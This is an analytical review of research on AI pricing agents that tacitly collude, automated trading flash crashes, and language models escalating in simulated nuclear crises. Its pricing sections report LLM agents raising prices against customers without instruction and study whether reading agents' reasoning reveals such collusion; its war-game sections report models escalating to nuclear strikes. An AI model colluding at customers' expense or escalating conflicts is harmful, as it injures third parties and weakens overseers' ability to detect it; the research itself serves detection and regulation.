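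The taxonomy is therefore a weak argument for funding the whole field, but a better guide to what a funder should investigate. It also supports common-sense reasons for the research better than extinction-focused ones, because it uses concrete examples "at a more modest scale" than the catastrophes in Critch's work. Someone worried about extinction would still have to show how a failure like the blocked ambulance or the exhausted fishery could grow into an extinction-level disaster.

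## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Sellers in the same market would usually earn more if they all kept their prices high. Competition law forbids them from agreeing to do this, but they can get the same result without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and competition law generally does not prohibit it. Software may make it easier, because a program can watch rivals' prices all day and respond to a cut immediately.

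### When high prices can last

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns 10 a day while both keep prices high, and 6 a day when both price competitively. If one station undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day, but the other then prices competitively forever. Undercutting therefore gains the station 5 once and loses it 4 on every later day.

Whether this is worth it depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of 1 earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

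δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) = 5/9.

In general, the threshold is (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit). Both stations must meet it, because one impatient station is enough to start the price war.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition and extends it to sellers who may not notice a price cut. If the other station notices with probability ρ, the threshold in the example becomes 5/(5 + 4ρ). The threshold is 5/9 if the other station always notices, 5/7 if it notices half the time, and 1, which no seller can meet, if it never notices. The threshold also rises with the price the sellers are trying to keep, because undercutting a higher price is more profitable.

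When the condition holds, high prices can last, but so can competitive prices, since neither station gains by raising its price alone. Experiments are needed to find out which outcome a pricing program will reach.

### Laboratory evidence

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports an influential early experiment with pricing programs that used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much long-run profit each price brings in each situation. The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. The result held when costs, demand and the number of sellers changed.

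Q-learning is slow, however. When Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs, they considered learning complete only after the preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. That would take more than 270 years for a shop that changed its prices daily. Some economists also doubt that the high prices in such experiments always come from collusion. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they may arise because the programs stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable. In that case better programs would compete harder, whereas improvements to programs that collude through punishment might make them better at colluding.

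Language models can keep prices high without long training on pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing sellers its own GPT-4 agent. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, but not the formula for demand. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, without any suggestion to collude, retaliate or avoid price wars, or any mention that the rival was a machine. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level.

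The researchers ran this experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and each run lasted 300 periods. One set repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both sellers would earn. The other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A manager could easily choose the first wording without meaning to collude.

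Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. They rewound a simulation and replaced the agent's written notes with notes from other runs about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had the first time, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. The main results held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

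*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found less collusion. With the profit-focused instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions that mentioned lower prices, the average price was below the competitive level.

Lee compared cheap models from four companies in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away. High prices can therefore be a mistake that hurts sellers as well as customers, and a high price alone does not show whether sellers are profiting from it or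 making that mistake.

### How fragile the collusion is

The sellers in these early experiments usually ran identical software, but real competitors differ. Keppo and colleagues tested which differences matter, using agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each kind of market 10 times for up to 1,000 periods, and stopped a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. They instructed patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents to use 0. Each unit cost 1 to supply, and the competitive price with two sellers was 1.47.

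| Market | Average price | Amount above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one agent sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A 32-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and a fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
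| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both weakened collusion. Theory correctly predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. With a wholly impatient seller, prices should not stay above the competitive level, yet they stayed 10% above it. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model held a high price early on and the smaller one learned to follow it, although this took more than twice as long as with two equal models.

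The figures for three or more sellers understate collusion because they are measured against the competitive price for two. In the same model of demand, competition lowers that price to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Three agents charged about 46% above the competitive price for three sellers, and four agents charged about 23% above the price for four. Collusion did become harder with five agents, which never settled on a stable price within 1,000 periods, but they still charged about 15% above the competitive price for five.

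A check with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, also suggests that "fragility" is too strong a word. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level on average. The markup was still 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data. All three average prices were above the monopoly price of 1.92, so these agents too were partly overcharging by mistake. The check had only five runs per condition.

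Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithms. Lee's results give reason for caution, at least where all the algorithms are language models, because mixed markets as a group were no less collusive than markets with one model. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, increased collusion, and only the market with one agent from each of the four companies was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. DeepSeek agents earned the largest share in mixed markets by pricing slightly below the others, while Gemini agents kept prices up and earned less. A rule that punished only the price leader would therefore miss the seller that profits most.

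### The same model can compete or collude

The way a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market for identical goods, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Competition should push prices almost down to cost, and with most of the standard learning programs they tested, it did.

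One experiment used Gemini 3 Flash to set prices in two ways. In the first, the model received the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices so high that customers received 15% of the surplus, the gap between what they were willing to pay and what the goods cost to supply. In the second, the model received only a summary of its own results and assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices every 25 or 50 periods. Customers received 95% of the surplus under this setup.

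To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market where the sellers' goods differed. Having sellers choose probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, removed roughly half of the price increase. This fits the theory, in which sellers cannot punish a price cut they do not see. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, also targeted data-sharing between competitors.

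Hiding a competitor's prices from an agent does not always keep prices low, though. In another run, one agent saw everything, but its opponent could not see the first agent's prices. The opponent learned from its own sales that customers would still buy at high prices. Near the end, customers paid an average of 0.26, when cost was 0.10 and the most they would accept was 0.36. When both agents saw each other's prices, the average was almost 0.36. These were single runs, so they show what can happen, but not how often. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

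A regulator who tested only the underlying model, or only its instructions, could therefore approve a system that would overcharge customers once deployed. The test would have to cover the whole system, including the data it receives and the competitors it faces.

### What an agent's written reasoning reveals

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to give regulators an advantage they lack with other software. If an agent writes that it will keep prices high to avoid a price war, someone could read that and intervene.

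Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether the factors that nine models named in their reasoning predicted their prices, and whether models that claimed to be competing or cooperating priced accordingly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive. With two sellers, it captured 98% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. It stated its cooperative intentions openly and acted on them, though the factors it named matched its behaviour rather poorly. GPT-5 named the right factors more reliably than any other model and still captured 56%. An agent's honest account of how it sets prices therefore doesn't guarantee that the prices are competitive.

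The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring "cannot detect" collusion goes too far. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified coordination by the Claude models from the models' reasoning alone. The results better support the paper's narrower conclusion that reading the reasoning is not enough by itself. Mistral 7B, for example, earned slightly more than competitive profits without using any cooperative language. The study also had few runs, with six per model in the markets with three sellers, and it classified intentions by searching for particular words.

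Agents' written reasoning can still help investigators. When Fish and colleagues replaced agents' notes, they found that what an agent writes can affect its price. Bichler and colleagues found that agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they saw full records and rival prices, compared with 3–6% when they saw only summaries of their own results. But an agent can learn to keep prices high without thinking about its rival, so investigators also need to examine the prices.

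### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt the software may differ in other ways from those that don't, they also used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

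Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This pattern points to weaker competition. If the software had only been better at estimating what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose competitors had not adopted it.

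In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. A summary of a later talk by her co-author Daniel Ershov, published by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. These figures are increases in the margin, not the price. If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, a driver would pay about 3 cents a litre more, a small loss that becomes large when added up across a country.

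*Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon Marketplace and concludes from this that much of the competition there is between bots. Lee cites work by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

This evidence does not show how much, if at all, language models have harmed real customers. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite Adams and colleagues, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But AI pricing includes much more than language models, and a firm can raise its markup because it has learned more about its customers. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that language-model pricing was too recent to have produced public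 data at scale. The laboratory studies show that language-model agents can overcharge in simple simulated markets, and the petrol study shows that older software probably did so in a real one.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

The agents in these experiments did much of what conflict researchers hope AI systems will do. A price war is a costly conflict for sellers, and the agents avoided one, many of them without communicating. In the petrol example, each station earns 4 more a day when they avoid a price war.

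Drivers pay more when stations don't undercut each other, and if the high prices stop some drivers from buying, drivers lose more than the stations gain. In the market with differing goods, Bichler and colleagues found that the most collusive deployment destroyed 12.9% of the total benefit that sellers and customers would have shared under competition. Because this harm comes from too much cooperation between sellers, research that makes agents better at cooperating could make it worse.

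Several remedies for conflict can also help sellers keep prices high. Agents that can verify facts about each other have less reason to fight, but sellers collude more easily when they can observe each other's prices. Programs that read each other's source code could use it to uphold a peace treaty or to maintain a monopoly price. When sellers fail to coordinate, as the players do in the concert game, buyers can be protected from high prices. An agent trained to dislike fights might also be slower to cut its prices.

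The harm to buyers therefore supports research on detecting and disrupting cooperation. Economists could look for suspicious patterns in price data, and regulators could test pricing systems against various simulated rivals before firms use them. Researchers have also begun to compare remedies. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate overcharging. Charging sellers for expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding an active new seller lowered them further.

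Simply telling AI agents not to collude has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents cut their price to 1.04, barely above cost. But Lee reports that in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study of sellers choosing how much to produce, a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, though outside enforcement did. Firms also have little reason to add an instruction that lowers their profits, and a regulator might not be able to check whether they had.

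Conflict researchers can fairly reply that the two kinds of research share a foundation. Regulators can use the condition for tacit collusion to break up cartels, diplomats can use it to sustain treaties, and methods for catching sellers that collude may also help to catch AI systems that collude against their overseers. This is a good reason to study when agents cooperate, but a weaker reason to build agents that cooperate more readily. Anyone who justifies building such agents by the harm AI systems already do would have to show that the agents will not use the same skills to overcharge customers.

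## Flash crashes in automated trading

Pricing programs can overcharge buyers by cooperating. Automated traders did a different kind of harm on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. The crash is one of the few large, well-documented cases of automated systems harming people by reacting to one another.

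### From the first sale to the five-second pause

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs that day's crash. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000.

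Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and fewer of them were offering to buy. Berman (2010) reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that there were standing orders to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts in the morning, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, and only 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. New York time.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article reprinted with the staff report's summary in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The company used a program with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next would be 900. If volume doubled, the target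 would double too, even if the extra trades came from dealers passing the same contracts back and forth.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They trade constantly but hold very little. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records from more than 15,000 E-mini accounts and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, those 16 accounts made up about a third of all trading, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Even with the slower market makers included, combined holdings stayed below 6,000 throughout, so these traders could only pass the fund's contracts along, not absorb them.

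By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price fell by about 3%. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those few seconds, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts.

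At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning. More buyers had arrived by then, and the price soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery.

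### The second collapse

The fall had already spread to shares through some traders who bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, a trade that normally keeps the two markets in line. Many firms that quote share prices had programs that stopped trading after a sharp move, and their staff then had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real. Berman recalled firms telling investigators that they could not trade if the data were wrong, and did not necessarily want to even if the data were right.

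With so many of these firms gone, some shares had almost no buyers. Procter & Gamble, a large consumer-goods company, was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose by more than 25% within five minutes. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have stopped the further fall. In other shares, orders to sell at any price matched with penny bids that dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote something.

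Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:00, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down, a smaller loss than when the plunge began.

### What caused the crash

The staff report treats the fund's sale as the trigger. Berman was unsure at first, because the program's sales did not line up with each fall in price and half of them came after the low point. The CFTC's second-by-second analysis persuaded him because it indicated that the sale changed how other traders behaved and took several minutes to have its full effect.

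Others have disputed this account. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the fund never sent orders designed to trade immediately against existing bids, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. If so, the fund was waiting for buyers rather than pushing the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found warning signs in trading patterns hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

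The size of the sale can't fully explain the crash. In the previous year, the E-mini market had handled two single-day sales at least as large, one of them by the same fund. For that earlier sale, the fund combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May, it sold that many in 20 minutes, in a much thinner market. The sale probably started the crash, but it would not have done so without both a selling rule that ignored price and time and a shortage of buyers.

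The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The abstract of the published version is more cautious, reporting that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. These findings are compatible. The programs traded as usual, and this time their usual trading added to the fall, which is more worrying than a malfunction would have been.

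### How reasonable rules produce a spiral

Each rule made sense for the person who chose it. Selling in proportion to volume normally keeps a large order from swamping the market. A dealer that limits its holdings avoids ruin if prices move against it, and a firm that cannot trust its data is wise to stop trading. But each program's response made conditions worse for the other traders, whose programs then responded too.

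A chain of automated sales becomes more dangerous the more strongly programs react to falling prices. If every 1% fall in price leads programs to sell enough to cause a further fall of k%, that fall causes another of k²%, and so on. For k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k)%, so an initial fall of 1% grows to 2% if k is 0.5 and to 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

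k rises when there are few buying orders, because the same sale then moves the price further. It also rises when many programs respond to the same signal in the same way, because they sell together. Speed matters because a pension fund that would buy at a 10% discount may need minutes to decide, and the programs can complete many rounds of selling before then. The exchange's five-second pause broke the loop by stopping the programs while buyers caught up.

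Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang that suggests why buyers can be scarce. In the model, staying in the market all the time is costly for dealers, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden rush of sales. A crash can then happen without any bad news about the companies whose shares are falling.

### Knight Capital's faulty software

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the loss occurred because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, and the new code reused the signal that activated it. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market and made 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

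Knight is poor evidence for research on interaction, though people sometimes mention it alongside the flash crash, because its server would have kept sending orders however other firms' programs behaved. A second technician checking the installation, or an automatic comparison of incoming and outgoing orders, might have prevented the loss. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

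The contrast is imperfect because Knight's trades moved some share prices by more than 10%, so other investors also gained or lost. Fixing one program might also have prevented the 2010 crash, since a price limit would have slowed the fund's sale. Even so, the fund's program was only one part of the loop, and testing it alone in a calm market would probably not have revealed the danger.

### Traders that learn

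Newer trading programs can learn their own strategies. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, modelled a market in which a few speculators have private information about an asset's value, then replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. A speculator who buys heavily on good news drives the price up and reveals the news to others, so all the speculators can earn more if each trades less aggressively. The simulated programs learned to do this without communicating, and their profits stayed above the competitive level while prices became less informative.

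Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. The first occurs when there is little random trading and many other investors ignore information. The programs can then infer from an unusual price that someone has traded aggressively, and they respond by trading aggressively themselves. The threat of this response keeps them all restrained, much as fear of a price war restrains petrol stations. The second is a learning error like the one some economists suspect in pricing experiments. After an unlucky loss, a program may give up aggressive trading even though it is usually profitable.

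Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which these programs do not have. He has a point about the word, and caution alone does not prove collusion, since competing speculators also have reason to trade cautiously. But the programs earned more than competing speculators would have, which matters more than what the behaviour is called. Programs that quote prices to other traders may behave similarly. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) recounts Cont and Xiong's finding that simulated dealers learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level.

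These experiments add to the evidence on collusion but are weak evidence about crashes, because the simulated speculators did harm by trading too gently, while the programs of 2010 did harm by selling too fast. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) raises a more relevant worry, that agents that share a model may also share its errors. If thousands of investors relied on the same few models, a single misreading of the news could make them all sell at once. That would raise k, though how much depends on how differently people instruct the models and how much money they entrust to them.

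### What the crash gives people reason to study

Flash crashes are worth preventing on common-sense grounds, but the lasting harm was much smaller than $1 trillion. Prices recovered, and more than 98% of the shares traded during the worst 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. Some investors did lose money permanently. If an automatic order sold a share at half its earlier price, the sale stood, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. However, the buyer gained what the seller lost. Knight's owners probably suffered a larger lasting loss than any single investor in the flash crash, but conflict research would not have fixed the fault that caused it.

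The crash supports one premise of conflict research, that systems can cause serious harm together while each does roughly what its owner wants. It gives little support to the rest of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, because no program made a threat or an offer, or held out for a better share. Better bargaining methods and surrogate goals would therefore not have applied.

The closest thing to conflict in these markets is the race between firms to trade faster. Aldridge describes it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each firm buys speed to avoid losing to faster rivals and competition removes the profit. One proposed remedy is the batch auction, which collects orders over a short interval and fills them all at a single price, so that arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. But no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's stock exchange replaced them with continuous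 trading in 2020, shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate.

Research on pauses also has to consider how one trader's pause affects the others. The exchange's halt stopped everyone at once and helped end the E-mini crash, while separate halts by individual firms left the share market without buyers. Berman compared the separate halts to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people cannot see. Regulators have since introduced pauses that apply to all trading in a stock. Researchers could test how such pauses should work when the traders are learning programs, and how much those programs must differ to keep them from all selling together.

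Older experiments suggest that market rules may matter more than how clever the traders are. Aldridge recounts that Gode and Sunder simulated a market of traders who bid at random but could not trade at a loss. These traders captured nearly as much of the available gains as human traders did, while random traders without that restriction did not. A funder worried about flash crashes should therefore prioritize market design over training agents to be more cooperative.

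Someone focused on preventing extinction has little reason to study stock markets for their own sake. The mechanism behind flash crashes would matter far more to them in a setting where nobody could cancel the results afterwards, such as a "flash war" between automated military systems.

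## Language models in simulated military crises

Researchers have no real war between automated systems to study, so they put AI models in charge of simulated countries. Rivera and colleagues (2024) used invented countries, and most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national-security experts a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

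### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises, in which each side could build a reputation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

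On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and separately chose the one it would really make, while its opponent did the same. The 30 possible moves ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each move a score that the models didn't see. Pulling all forces back to their starting positions scored 0, hinting at nuclear weapons 125, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher-scoring move gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

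Moves at the nuclear levels also had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than intended. Only the side that made the move learned that this was an accident.

The models never chose any of the eight moves that scored below zero, which ranged from symbolic concessions to surrender. Payne concludes that they never accommodated an opponent or withdrew, even when they were losing badly. However, in 45 moves, about 7% of the total, they returned all their forces to the starting line. Payne counts this as keeping the status quo, though it might well be called a withdrawal.

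Threats seldom worked. The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent chose a milder move on the next turn only 27% of the time. Payne says that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but these numbers do not quite establish that, because the other 73% includes opponents who carried on as before. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, so its opponents had good reason to ignore them.

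Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more than that of the other two models. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average move score without a deadline | Average move score with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
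| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike. This makes strategic sense, because fear of retaliation restrains a player only while there are turns left in which the opponent can retaliate.

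But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the end of the regime. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He does report that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which supports his view that the deadline mattered.

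The scoring probably encouraged aggression too. A side lost territory whenever the other side escalated further than it did, and a threat to destroy cities gained little until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models saw the results of every earlier turn, so they could learn that escalating further helped them. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but territory decided the winner, and one side could gain it only by taking it from the other. The games are therefore a poor test of whether models can find a settlement that both sides prefer to war.

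The simulations are more informative about accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering this, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened by accident, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a series of limited strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. Gemini launched the third on purpose.

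Admitting the accident might not have helped, because a state that had attacked deliberately would also want to call it an accident. Fearon found this problem of private information in ordinary crises, and a more honest model would not solve it without some way to prove what had happened.

### What the 95% figure counts

This experiment is best known for one figure, 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used such a weapon in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the same percentage to threats. Both versions have a basis in Payne's results, in which at least one side reached the level he labels tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95%.

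Payne defines nuclear use as any move scoring 450 or more, but two of the moves above 450 are only threats to attack cities. If he applied this threshold literally, he would have counted games in which a model made such a threat without using a weapon. His totals also include accidents, since he attributes to GPT-5.2 two all-out attacks that it did not choose. So a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon in at most 20 games.

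The figure is also a share of games, not of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, repeats it as the models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which suggests a much higher rate per decision. Games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 9% chance of reaching the nuclear level, about 95% of games of that length would reach it at least once.

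Only GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed below that level. It lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than hinting at nuclear weapons.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured single decisions on a much larger scale. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Its experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalating a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

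In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Models chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers; both of these models are Chinese. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

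This result looks very different from Payne's partly because it is measured per decision and his is measured per game. A 2% chance per decision would produce at least one nuclear strike in about 47% of games as long as his. The rest of the gap may come from his scoring, an opponent who hits back, or differences between the models. GPT-5.2 is the only model version used in both experiments.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

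The team ran the models at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers and shuffled the options each time. The shuffling probably explains little of the variation in their answers, since the models only slightly preferred options in particular positions in the escalation questions. Less randomness would presumably make the answers more repeatable but not better. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

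To see why instability matters, suppose two models each recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of answers. The first always does so in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the others, so testers could work out which crises trigger the recommendation and warn users about them. The second has a 20% chance of doing so in any scenario, so testers could give no such warning. An officer who put the same crisis to the second model five times would have a 67% chance of seeing at least one nuclear recommendation. DeepSeek resembles the second model, since 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear ones.

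Averages over thousands of answers still support the claim that GLM favoured nuclear threats more than ERNIE did on these questions. But one answer to one crisis is weak evidence about a model, and Payne had too few games to replay each crisis many times. This weakens the case for the personalities he infers, such as Claude the "calculating hawk" and Gemini the "madman". GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to dismiss. The model reached the nuclear-use level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, though the stories used in the games might.

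Changing the country that models advised affected how often they chose nuclear options more than adding alarming sentences did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while the added sentences raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points for any model. Some of the difference between countries may be appropriate because states have different nuclear doctrines. For example, models advising China sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Tests on invented countries would not detect these differences.

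A model's behaviour in a crisis also poorly predicted its behaviour in arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. The arms-control questions allowed only yes or no answers. When the team added "none of the above" as an option in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Bargaining relies on conditional offers, but neither experiment gave models much opportunity to negotiate them.

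### Flash war and the case against fearing AI launches

Neither experiment simulates a flash war, in which automated systems escalate a conflict by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former US Army Ranger, explained the idea to 80,000 Hours by comparing it to stock market flash crashes. Payne's models took turns rather than acting in real time, and the models in the benchmark had no opponent.

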